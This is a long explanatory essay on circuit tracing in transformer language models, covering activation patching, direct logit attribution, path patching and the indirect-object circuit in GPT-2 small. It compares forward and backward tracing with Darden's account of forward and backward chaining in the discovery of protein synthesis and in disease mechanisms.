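# Forward and backward chaining in tracing neural network circuits

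## What a circuit trace is, and three meanings of direction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns transformers, the type of network behind present-day language models. One of the field's main activities is circuit tracing, which means identifying the parts of a network's computation on a prompt that produce a particular behaviour. When a researcher gives a model the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and it continues with "Rome", she knows the input and the output but not the computation between them. To trace it, she can start from "Rome", find which parts of the network raised its score, and then find what fed into those parts. Or she can start from "Colosseum" and find which parts respond to it and what they pass on.

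In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that a record of inputs and outputs is weak evidence about mechanism, because two systems can give the same answers in different ways. One of them might have memorised the answers, for example. A complete mathematical description of the network would not help much either, since it would be one enormous function with no indication of which terms matter for "Rome". They use a definition of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Networks are well suited to such interventions because a researcher can overwrite any number inside one and let it continue running.

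### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. Most work on circuits follows the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that identifies the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far. The stream does no processing of its own, but it carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

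Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the position it writes to and a key vector at each position it may read from. It compares the query with each key and scales the results into weights that add up to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much the head reads from each position. The head then averages the information at those positions, using these weights, and adds the result to the stream. In the Colosseum prompt, a head at the last token could put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and bring over information about where the building stands. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separate from what it carries across, so explaining one does not explain the other.

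Each layer normally also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a nonlinear component that processes each position separately and so cannot move information between positions. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A final step turns these scores into probabilities.

The simplest route through the network skips every layer and carries a token's embedding along the residual stream directly to the unembedding. This route uses no information from other positions, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other route goes through at least one head or MLP, and a deep model has a great many such routes.

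### The network as a graph

Each component adds its output to a shared sum, so it can influence any later component, even one many layers away. It is therefore natural to draw the network as a computational graph, with components as nodes and possible influences as edges. The graph's size depends on what counts as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) had between 234 and 1,188 nodes per model when they used attention heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they used individual MLP neurons instead.

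The number of edges grows faster than the number of components. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. That gives 157 components that write to the stream (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 25 places that read from it (the attention input and the MLP input of every layer, and the logits). Joining each writer to every reader downstream of it yields 2,041 edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives the same figure, and 43,993 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Any subset of the edges could in principle be the part that matters. The small GPT-2 has 2 to the power of 2,041 subsets, which is too many to try, so the search needs an order and therefore a place to start.

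A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tests this claim by corrupting every edge outside the circuit and checking whether the model still performs the task. A circuit is more faithful the more closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own. The paper defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph that passes this test, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, write that researchers typically test only whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming to have found the smallest one.

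The resulting circuit also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani ran two automated methods on the same tasks and models, and the two circuits for a given task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. It is therefore safer to treat a circuit as a hypothesis than as an object that any competent search would find.

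### Activation patching

Activation patching is the basic experiment for testing whether a component matters. The researcher replaces the component's activation (the numbers it produces on a prompt) with its value from another run and measures the change in output. The two runs use a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt of the same form with a different correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English prompts about a landmark's location, so differences in the network's activations should relate to which landmark is named.

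A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Components that raise every city's logit equally don't change it. It also responds more evenly than probability does. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Suppose the researcher records all activations on the Colosseum prompt. She then runs the Louvre prompt several times, each time overwriting one component with its recorded value. The numbers here are invented:

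| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Colosseum) | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Corrupted (Louvre) | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with one MLP output from the clean run | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with one head output from the clean run | 8.2 | 10.8 | −2.6 |

To compare components she can use the share of performance that each patch restores, in the form that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives for a study of how models count characters:

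share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

This is (2 + 3) / (5 + 3), or about 63 per cent, for the MLP and 0.4 / 8, or 5 per cent, for the head. In this model, the MLP carries much of the information that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre, and the head carries little.

The experiment finds only components that differ between the two prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. Patching between them can locate the components that separate "Paris" from "Rome", but not those that determine that the answer should be a city.

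The result also depends on which run supplies the activation and which receives it. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different answers. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's output alone does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings it back fully, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of everything upstream. Denoising alone would therefore find only the last step of the mechanism,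 while noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

Patching is slow at scale because every component needs its own run of the network. The neuron-level graphs of Li and Subramani would require hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of a patch from gradients, which they compute backward from the output. This makes the terms "forward" and "backward" easy to confuse.

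### Three meanings of "forward" and "backward"

The network computes in only one direction. Tokens come in, each layer adds to the residual stream, and logits come out. A head in layer 5 can influence an MLP in layer 9, but not the reverse. Arrows in a circuit diagram point in this direction regardless of how the researcher found the connections.

A method of analysis also has a direction, which is the order in which it calculates. Activation patching uses the forward pass, the ordinary run of the network from input to output. Gradient methods add a backward pass. A gradient measures how much some later quantity, such as the logit of "Rome", would change if an earlier activation changed slightly. Software finds it by starting at the later quantity and applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer toward the input. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of a single score to every earlier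 activation, which makes gradient methods appealing for large models. As *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash* (2023) notes, the forward pass of a network has nothing to do with "forward mode" differentiation, despite the similar names. Forward mode is a way of calculating derivatives that begins at the inputs.

Direction can also mean the order of inquiry, which depends on which stage the researcher treats as known. Forward chaining means inferring a later stage of a mechanism from an earlier one, and backward chaining means inferring an earlier stage from a later one. Both terms come from artificial intelligence, where they named ways of drawing inferences in rule-based systems. Philosophers of biology later borrowed them to describe how scientists discover mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues draw much the same distinction for networks when they write that one can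 describe a component by what causes it to activate or by what happens after it does, and preferably by both.

These orders can differ. Suppose a researcher has established that a certain activation in layer 10 stands for the Colosseum, and wants to know what it does next. She calculates the gradients of two logits with respect to the strength of that activation and gets 0.8 for "Rome" and −0.1 for "Paris" (invented numbers again). The software calculates backward from the logits to layer 10, but she is chaining forward, because she reasons from an activation she already understands to its later effect, a higher score for "Rome".

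The reverse combination is just as common. A researcher who patches one component after another to learn what produced "Rome" uses only forward passes, but she reasons backward from the known output to its causes. Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising two "directions" of patching, but they mean only which run supplies the activations. That doesn't determine whether the researcher reasons forward or backward. Attribution graphs, which show how parts of a network contribute to an output on one prompt, can cause the same confusion. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculate the edges with a backward pass and then present a flow of information from prompt to output.

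*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a working version of the layer-10 calculation. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in this case of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at some earlier layer. The gradients are computed by backpropagation and averaged across positions and a thousand prompts. Applying the averaged table to an activation from the middle of the network gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. The calculation runs from the end of the network toward the middle, but the list describes the activation's effects on the output.

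A lens of this kind is useful because researchers can interpret a language model's first and last layers without any theory of the network, but not the layers in between. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last, the unembedding turns it directly into scores for the next token. In the middle layers, a great many signals have to share the same space. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1. Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A researcher who starts tracing in the middle therefore has to establish what her starting point represents, which she would already know at either end.

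## Forward and backward chaining in molecular biology

In the early 1950s, biologists studying how cells make proteins also knew more about the ends of the process than about its middle. The process began with DNA, the material of the genes, and ended with a protein, a chain of amino acids in a definite order, but nobody could say what happened in between. Paul Zamecnik's Boston laboratory later found several of the missing stages. He recalls in *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones* (1969) that he and a colleague ended a 1950 survey of the field with a couplet by Robert Frost about a secret that sits in the middle.

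The philosopher of science Lindley Darden used this episode to explain how researchers can work from a stage they know to one they don't. She developed the account largely with Carl Craver, and they expanded it into a book, *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers who took up mechanisms around the turn of the twenty-first century worked mostly from detailed case studies of twentieth-century biology. Darden's account of chaining is also based on history, with protein synthesis as its main example.

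### Mechanisms and gaps

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as bonding or unwinding. In DNA replication, the starting condition is one double helix and the end condition is two. The helix unwinds, free bases bond to the exposed bases, and each old strand ends up paired with a new one.

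A description of a mechanism has productive continuity if each stage gives rise to the next without gaps. If a biologist writes the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. Machamer and colleagues count the first arrow as missing until she can name the activity that turns A into B, even if she has excellent evidence that B always follows A. Darden, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *The Product Guides the Process*, make a similar complaint about causal graphs, whose unlabelled edges show that one thing affects another but not which activity is responsible.

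Most descriptions of mechanisms start out incomplete. A mechanism schema is an abstract outline with roles that particular components have yet to fill. DNA → RNA → protein is a schema for protein synthesis, which a biologist can fill in with a particular gene's sequence. Machamer and colleagues reserve "sketch" for an outline with stages that nobody can fill in yet. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, calls a component a black box if its role is unknown, a grey box if biologists know its role but not what carries it out, and a glass box once good evidence supports it.

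Every field also has a level at which its explanations stop. Molecular biologists usually stop once they can describe a stage in terms of molecules and their bonds, and seldom go on to the quantum mechanics of the bond. This leaves a fairly short list of possible activities, such as fitting together by shape, bonding or diffusing, which helps them guess what happens in an unknown stage.

### Schemas, modules and chains

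*Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (Darden, 2002) describes three strategies for constructing a hypothesis about a mechanism. They differ in how much of the mechanism a researcher works on at once.

Schema instantiation starts from an outline of the whole and fills in its roles. For example, a selection schema has a stage that produces variants, an interaction that challenges them, and a resulting benefit for some of them. Filling it in with finches, beaks and hard seeds in a drought gives a case of natural selection, while filling it in with immune cells gives the clonal selection theory of how the body produces the right antibodies.

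An outline can fit a new case and still leave something out. Darden's example starts with the genes that bacteria use to digest lactose. A repressor protein binds to the DNA and keeps these genes switched off until the sugar removes it. The same outline describes how bacteria switch off the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan, except that tryptophan helps the repressor bind instead of removing it. But experiments on the tryptophan genes gave anomalous results, and biologists had to add a second control mechanism that has no counterpart in the lactose case.

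Modular subassembly builds a hypothesis out of known working parts, such as types of receptor or enzyme. Discovering a new part makes new hypotheses possible, including wrong ones. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA. It turned out to explain how retroviruses insert themselves into a host's genes. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues also proposed that bacteria might use it to direct their own mutations toward useful ones, but later work showed that they do not.

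Forward and backward chaining work at the finest grain, one stage at a time. Darden thinks chaining is likely to be available even when there is no suitable schema or familiar module, because it requires only some knowledge, or a conjecture, about entities and activities somewhere in the mechanism. It also works for cycles, since a researcher can start from any stage they can isolate. In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, published the same year, Darden and Craver (2002) call backward chaining "backtracking".

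The terms come from rule-based systems. *Rules in Production Systems* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) describes forward chaining as following a written rule "if P, then Q" from P to Q, and backward chaining as following it from Q to P. A biologist has no written list of rules, so she has to work out each step from what she knows about the things involved.

### Activity-enabling properties and activity signatures

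Two kinds of evidence make chaining possible. An activity-enabling property of an entity shows what the entity can do in the next stage. An activity signature is a trace on an entity that shows what kind of activity produced it.

Hydrogen bonding provides an example of both. It is a weak attraction between molecules with slight electric charges in the right places. Each DNA base has a shape and a pattern of charges that match those of one other kind of base. These are activity-enabling properties, so a biologist who sees an exposed base can infer that its complement may bond to it next. A weak attachment between two molecular components, of the kind hydrogen bonds produce, is an activity signature. Darden and colleagues write that a biologist who finds one can conclude that polar bonding took place in the previous stage.

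Neither inference is certain. A property shows what a molecule can do, but the molecule may be able to do several things, only one of which happens in the cell. A trace may be consistent with more than one earlier activity.

Darden's clearest case of forward chaining comes from Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. They had found that the bases on one strand pair with those on the other according to a fixed rule, and remarked that this pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". If the strands separate, each exposed base can attract only its complement. If complements then line up along both strands, the result is two helices identical to the first. The known structure left little room for alternatives because the next stage used the bases' most distinctive property.

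### Forward from DNA

The step from DNA to protein was much harder. Watson had sketched the route in 1952, with an unknown stage in the middle in which RNA carried the pattern of bases from the nucleus to the rest of the cell. The idea that RNA was involved came from observing cells rather than from reasoning about DNA. *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) describes how biologists noticed around 1940 that cells rich in RNA make more protein. Experiments on amoebae later showed that a cell can keep making protein after it loses its nucleus and the DNA inside it.

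The order of bases in DNA could pass to RNA through the same kind of pairing that copies DNA. But a cell then has to turn the order of bases into an order of amino acids, which have no matching pattern of hydrogen bonds. Base pairing had made the earlier steps obvious, but it did not suggest how this step worked.

In 1953 the physicist George Gamow proposed that the double helix had diamond-shaped cavities, each between two neighbouring base pairs, and that a cavity's shape determined which amino acid settled in it. The amino acids then joined into a chain. Three of the four bases around a cavity determined its shape, since the fourth followed from the pairing rule. This gave twenty possible shapes, matching the number of kinds of amino acid in proteins.

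Crick took the model apart in a paper that he circulated privately in early 1955. Fry lists his objections, several of which rested on facts about finished proteins:

- An amino acid in a chain takes up about as much room as one base pair, whereas Gamow's cavities spanned two.
- Each base pair bordered two cavities, so it would have restricted which amino acids could sit next to each other. Crick checked this against the few protein sequences then available, which Fred Sanger had determined, and concluded that code words probably do not overlap.
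- The cavities had no direction, so a cell would have made every chain and its reverse equally often.
- Nothing on the surface of a nucleic acid seemed able to tell similar amino acids apart, such as valine and leucine. Crick considered this the most important objection.

Watson had meanwhile moved the cavities from DNA to RNA in a diagram of February 1954, because he knew of evidence that proteins do not form directly on DNA. Most of the cell's RNA is in ribosomes, the particles where proteins form. In the late 1950s, biologists found that ribosomal RNA differs very little between species, although DNA differs a great deal. According to Machamer and colleagues, this finding ruled out Watson's RNA version, because ribosomal RNA was unlikely to have enough differently shaped cavities to account for the variety of proteins.

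Gamow's and Watson's proposals had no gaps between stages. They named entities, gave them an activity (fitting by shape) and led to the right kind of product. Machamer and colleagues accept that these proposals made protein synthesis intelligible even though they were false. Stegmann (2016), in *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, similarly concludes that by a genetic "code" scientists in the 1950s meant a sketch of how nucleic acids could put amino acids in order. A description can therefore have the productive continuity that a complete explanation requires and still be wrong.

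### Backward from the peptide bond

Biochemists started with the protein and asked what could have formed the covalent peptide bonds that join its amino acids. From the 1930s to the early 1950s, the usual answer was proteases, the enzymes that break proteins down. Chemical reactions can often run both ways, so an enzyme that breaks a bond might also make it. Each protease cuts only between particular amino acids, so several working together might even assemble a specific chain.

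This backward inference was plausible but wrong. Fry notes that calculations of the energy involved had counted against it since 1938, yet Zamecnik still accepted it in 1950. A peptide bond can't be used to identify the enzyme that made it, but it is evidence that something supplied a good deal of energy, which turned out to be the more useful clue. In Darden's reconstruction, biochemists reasoned that such a strong bond required a high-energy intermediate in the step just before, between the free amino acid and the finished chain.

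The experiments used amino acids labelled with radioactive atoms, so researchers could follow them into protein. Slices of living tissue took up these amino acids only when supplied with ATP, the molecule cells use to deliver energy. But tissue slices cannot be taken apart, so Philip Siekevitz, working in Zamecnik's laboratory, ground up rat liver and separated it in a centrifuge. None of the fractions made protein by itself. When he recombined the microsomes (fragments that contain ribosomes) with the liquid left over after spinning, synthesis returned to its original level, which showed that the liquid contained something essential.

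In 1955 Mahlon Hoagland, Zamecnik's colleague, reported what part of it did. Enzymes in the liquid attached each amino acid to a piece of ATP:

amino acid + ATP → amino acid–AMP + pyrophosphate

The product on the right, an amino acid bound to AMP, is the kind of high-energy intermediate that backward reasoning predicted. There was early evidence that each amino acid had its own enzyme.

Biochemists could get no further by studying the chemistry of the peptide bond, because the bond is of the same kind whichever amino acids it joins, and so does not determine their order. Their schema contained reactants, energy, enzymes, an intermediate and a product. It had no role for a template that puts amino acids in order, because a template is neither a reactant nor a product. Machamer and colleagues reproduce a diagram that Zamecnik drew in 1953, which shows where the energy comes from and where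 the protein forms, but includes no nucleic acid and no step that orders the amino acids.

Despite the omission, Zamecnik's group had been aware since 1944 that DNA must have some role, according to a letter he wrote in 1999. But they had no way of getting from the peptide bond to that role.

### The adaptor and transfer RNA

Crick's 1955 paper proposed a link between DNA and protein. He concluded that DNA offers "a specific pattern of hydrogen bonds, and very little else", and that amino acids cannot use this pattern, so something else must sit between them. He suggested that each amino acid has its own small molecule, with a surface that could form hydrogen bonds with the template, and a special enzyme that joins the amino acid to that molecule. The molecule would carry its amino acid to the matching place on the template, where the amino acid would join the growing chain. His colleague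 Sydney Brenner named this the adaptor hypothesis.

The adaptor follows from constraints at both ends. It has to bind to a nucleic acid in a way that nucleic acids allow, and it has to hold an amino acid, because proteins are made of amino acids. In a 1957 lecture, Crick thought the adaptor most likely contained nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, since it could then bind to the template by the same base pairing found in DNA.

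Hardly anyone took up the adaptor idea. Watson wrote back that he disliked it. Brenner remembered biochemists objecting at a meeting in 1956 that if the twenty enzymes it required existed, they would have found them already. Fry warns that Brenner was recalling this 58 years later. Hoagland's group was finding these enzymes at the time of the meeting.

Hoagland and Zamecnik knew nothing of the hypothesis. They mixed radioactive leucine (an amino acid) and ATP with the liver fraction that contained the enzymes and found that the leucine became bound to a small RNA:

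amino acid–AMP + small RNA → amino acid–RNA + AMP

Hoagland then isolated the labelled RNA and added it to microsomes. Most of the radioactivity moved into protein, even with a large excess of unlabelled leucine present. The excess would have diluted the label if the labelled leucine had first separated from the RNA, so the leucine must have passed directly from the RNA to the protein. The group published the result in 1957, and the small RNA is now known as transfer RNA.

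Watson told Hoagland about the adaptor in late 1956, and Hoagland saw at once that it explained his results. Crick learned of the RNA in January 1957 but doubted that the whole molecule was the adaptor. He had imagined an adaptor of about three nucleotides, enough to pair with one code word. Transfer RNA was about sixty nucleotides long, and he thought it too large to get into the ribosome. He suggested that the enzymes first cut it into pieces. Zamecnik suspected that three nucleotides were too few for an enzyme to recognize, but he too doubted that the whole molecule could be the adaptor. The Boston laboratory looked for the pieces from 1957 to 1959 without success, and by Fry's reckoning biochemists accepted only around the end of 1960 that the intact molecule was the adaptor.

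Crick had inferred the adaptor's role correctly but got its size wrong. The adaptor had to be long enough to recognize a code word by base pairing, but that requirement set no maximum length, and transfer RNA's other functions were still unknown.

Both sides still assumed that the template, which sets the order of the amino acids, was ribosomal RNA. The template is actually messenger RNA, a copy of the gene that travels to the ribosome, and biologists identified it only in the early 1960s. Fry writes that no one in the 1950s had looked for it. Its discovery completed the chain from DNA to protein. DNA sets the order of the bases in messenger RNA, transfer RNAs pair with those bases, and the ribosome holds the amino acids they carry in position to bond.

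Darden describes the discovery of how cells make proteins as the joining of two lines of work. Molecular biologists reasoned forward from DNA, and biochemists reasoned backward from the protein. Zamecnik compared them to teams building a railway from different ends. The molecular biologists contributed the idea that hydrogen bonding orders the amino acids, and the biochemists contributed the molecule that does this bonding and its energy supply.

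### Advice from hindsight

The history does not divide neatly into forward and backward chaining. Hoagland's test with labelled RNA ran forward, from an intermediate to the protein it became part of. Crick used facts about finished proteins to reject a forward inference from DNA. The biochemists added transfer RNA to their chain because of an unexpected laboratory result, not because their reasoning required it.

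Fry goes further and argues that Hoagland and Zamecnik had no guiding theory and set out to take the cell's machinery apart and see what it contained. Hoagland later wrote that grand theory had neither replaced nor guided that work. Fry thinks attempts to predict complicated molecular systems usually fail because they cannot allow for undiscovered components. He regards the adaptor prediction as a rare exception, but he finds no record that anyone set out to test it.

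This is a problem if chaining is meant to describe how the discovery happened, but Darden offers it as advice. She calls her strategies "compiled hindsight", lessons that a philosopher can extract from past cases. She claims that scientists could have used them, whether or not they did. She does not claim that her list is complete or that any one strategy will help in every case.

On this reading, the protein synthesis case suggests that knowledge of one stage can narrow the possibilities for the next, sometimes to a single good candidate, as with the copying of DNA. How far it narrows them depends on whether researchers have identified the property that matters and whether they already know of the kind of component that comes next. Gamow picked the wrong property, while the biochemists had the right one but no place for RNA in their schema.

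### Cystic fibrosis

Medical researchers face a similar task when they know that a gene causes a disease but not how. Darden and colleagues drew disease mechanisms as chains that run from a genetic variant to the symptoms, with black boxes for missing stages and arrows coloured to show the strength of the evidence. One of their examples is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that affects the lungs, pancreas and other organs. Researchers identified the gene responsible, *CFTR*, in 1989. It codes for a protein that moves chloride ions across the membranes of the cells lining these organs.

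The most common mutation among patients in the United States removes three DNA bases. The early stages follow one from another:

1. The protein lacks one amino acid.
2. It folds into the wrong shape.
3. The cell destroys some of the misfolded copies and releases the rest.
4. Cells in the lungs, pancreas and sweat glands end up with an abnormal supply of the protein, which disturbs the transport of chloride.

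Researchers can reason forward through these stages with some confidence because the first ones are part of protein synthesis, which they already understand. As of 2017, they still disagreed about how the lungs then fill with thick mucus and become inflamed and infected. One hypothesis attributed the mucus to the disturbed salt balance. Another held that neutrophils, immune cells that gather to fight bacteria and then break down, also contributed. It was also unclear why some patients become more ill than others with the same mutations.

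Because both the mutation and the symptoms are known, a researcher can approach the remaining boxes from either side. For each box, Darden and colleagues suggest asking whether the stage before it has properties that indicate what comes next, and whether the stage after it has traces of what came before. The number of boxes that need filling depends on the purpose. A doctor who could replace the faulty gene would not need to know how the mucus forms, but attempts at gene therapy had not worked by 2017. Drugs that act on later stages, for example by helping the protein fold, looked more promising, and a researcher needs detailed knowledge of a stage to design a drug that acts on it.

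For many other diseases, even the starting point is uncertain. Studies that compare the genomes of many people have linked more than 160 places in the genome to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Some of the variants they identify don't contribute to the disease but tend to be inherited with others that do. A researcher who reasons forward from one of these will look for a mechanism that doesn't exist, so when Darden and colleagues start a chain from a variant found this way, they begin with a single black box and a question mark.

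## The case for starting at the output, as made by path patching

A circuit trace that starts at the output starts from the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, so its starting point cannot be irrelevant, as a genetic variant can be. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small by working backward from the logits, and report in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this was the easiest way to uncover it.

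The output also provides a number to measure, usually a logit difference. Researchers can rank components by their effect on this number, ignore those that have none, and then look for what affects the few that matter. In GPT-2 small, each round of this search has at most 144 candidates, one per attention head, and researchers never have to consider all the possible subsets of edges.

The choice of output metric also narrows the search, since a logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, treat this narrowness as an advantage. They expect to need fewer paths to explain the model's score for the right token than its scores for every token. They also define a behaviour by a particular dataset, and warn that an explanation that works on one set of prompts often fails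 on another.

### Direct logit attribution

The quickest way to begin is direct logit attribution, which needs only one run of the model. Because the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the logits into one contribution per component. In the Colosseum example, a component's contribution to the logit difference is

contribution = output · (u_Rome − u_Paris) / s

Here u_Rome and u_Paris are the unembedding's vectors for the two tokens, the dot is the dot product, and s is a scaling factor. The clean run in the earlier example had a logit difference of 5. Attribution might divide this into 3.5 from the MLPs, 2 from the heads and −0.5 from the embedding.

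The scaling factor s comes from layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before anything reads it. The factor depends on the whole stream, so a change in one component's output slightly changes every other component's contribution. Researchers usually keep s fixed at its value from the original run, which makes the result an approximation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) used fine-tuning to remove the normalization from all the GPT-2 models, with little loss of performance. In the resulting models, attribution gives the exact direct effect.

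A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logits. It can also have an indirect effect by changing what later components do. Activation patching measures the total of the two, because everything after the patch responds to it. A head that controls where a later head attends may add almost nothing to the logits itself, so attribution will miss it. Activation patching will detect it, but won't show which later head it works through.

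### Path patching

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure the effect of one component on another. The researcher chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the logits or one of the three inputs of a later head: its query, its keys or its values (the information it carries across from the positions it reads). She also needs an original prompt and a new one that lacks the information required for the task. The method uses four runs of the model:

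1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the new prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its value from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its original value, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalization. Record what each receiver would get as a result.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receivers the recorded values, and let everything after them compute as usual. Measure the logit difference.

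Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head, so any change in the final logit difference must have come through the chosen connection. The term "direct" is slightly loose here, since the route may still pass through MLPs. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter version, which subtracts the sender's original output from the receiver's input and adds the new one.

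As with ordinary activation patching, all the runs go forward while the researcher chains backward, here from a known receiver to its senders.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from single connections to any set of paths between input and output. They give each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that each add their output to a running sum, the calculation is

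output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path, so they number the copies:

output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

If a researcher thinks the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, she can test this by taking x3 from a different prompt and leaving the other copies unchanged. If she is right, the output should stay the same. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this often makes path-by-path evaluation impractical.

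This version of path patching tests an explanation that the researcher already has. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to test a standard account of how a two-layer model continues a phrase it has seen before, in which one kind of head passes information to another. They scored the account on a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the second kind of head does nothing. The account had no gaps between its stages, but it scored 28 per cent, leaving most of the behaviour unexplained. Adding further paths raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

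### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, while "John" is the subject and appears twice. They generated such prompts from 15 templates. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. Path patching also requires new prompts, which they made by putting three unrelated names into the same templates, so that no name was repeated and no answer was clearly right.

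The researchers began with the logits as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The intervention showed that these five heads influence the choice between the names without going through another head, but it did not show how they do so.

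Wang and colleagues looked at what the heads attend to. The three that raise the logit of the right answer put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more attention they paid to a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers then calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to one name. In over 95 per cent of cases that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They inferred that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. The other two heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid being too confident when it is wrong.

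If name movers copy whatever they attend to, something has to direct them to "Mary". It could act through their queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because these seemed only to carry the name. They also set aside the key at "Mary", because the word comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. They based neither decision on a patching experiment. They focused on the queries and used path patching to find that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 affect them. When they patched all four heads at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". The four heads therefore keep attention away from the subject, and the researchers called them S-inhibition heads.

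It was less clear what information these heads supply. They attend mainly to the second "John", yet they stop the name movers from attending to the first. Wang and colleagues proposed that they send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appears. To separate them, they patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some had different names, for example, and others had "Mary" and the first "John" swapped. The resulting logit differences were:

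| Signal for the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone made the model prefer "John", while inverting the name signal alone only halved its preference for "Mary". This is good evidence that both signals are present and that position matters more, but the researchers could not say exactly how the heads encode either one.

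The S-inhibition heads get the first John's position by reading from the second, so an earlier component must have already brought it there. This inference is backward chaining much as Darden describes it. Wang and colleagues used path patching on the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads that could fill this role. Two (0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first. They do the same with repeated tokens in random text, so the researchers called them duplicate token heads. The other two (5.5 and 6.9) attend to the token just after the first "John", which is typical of induction heads. These heads, already known from other models, find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

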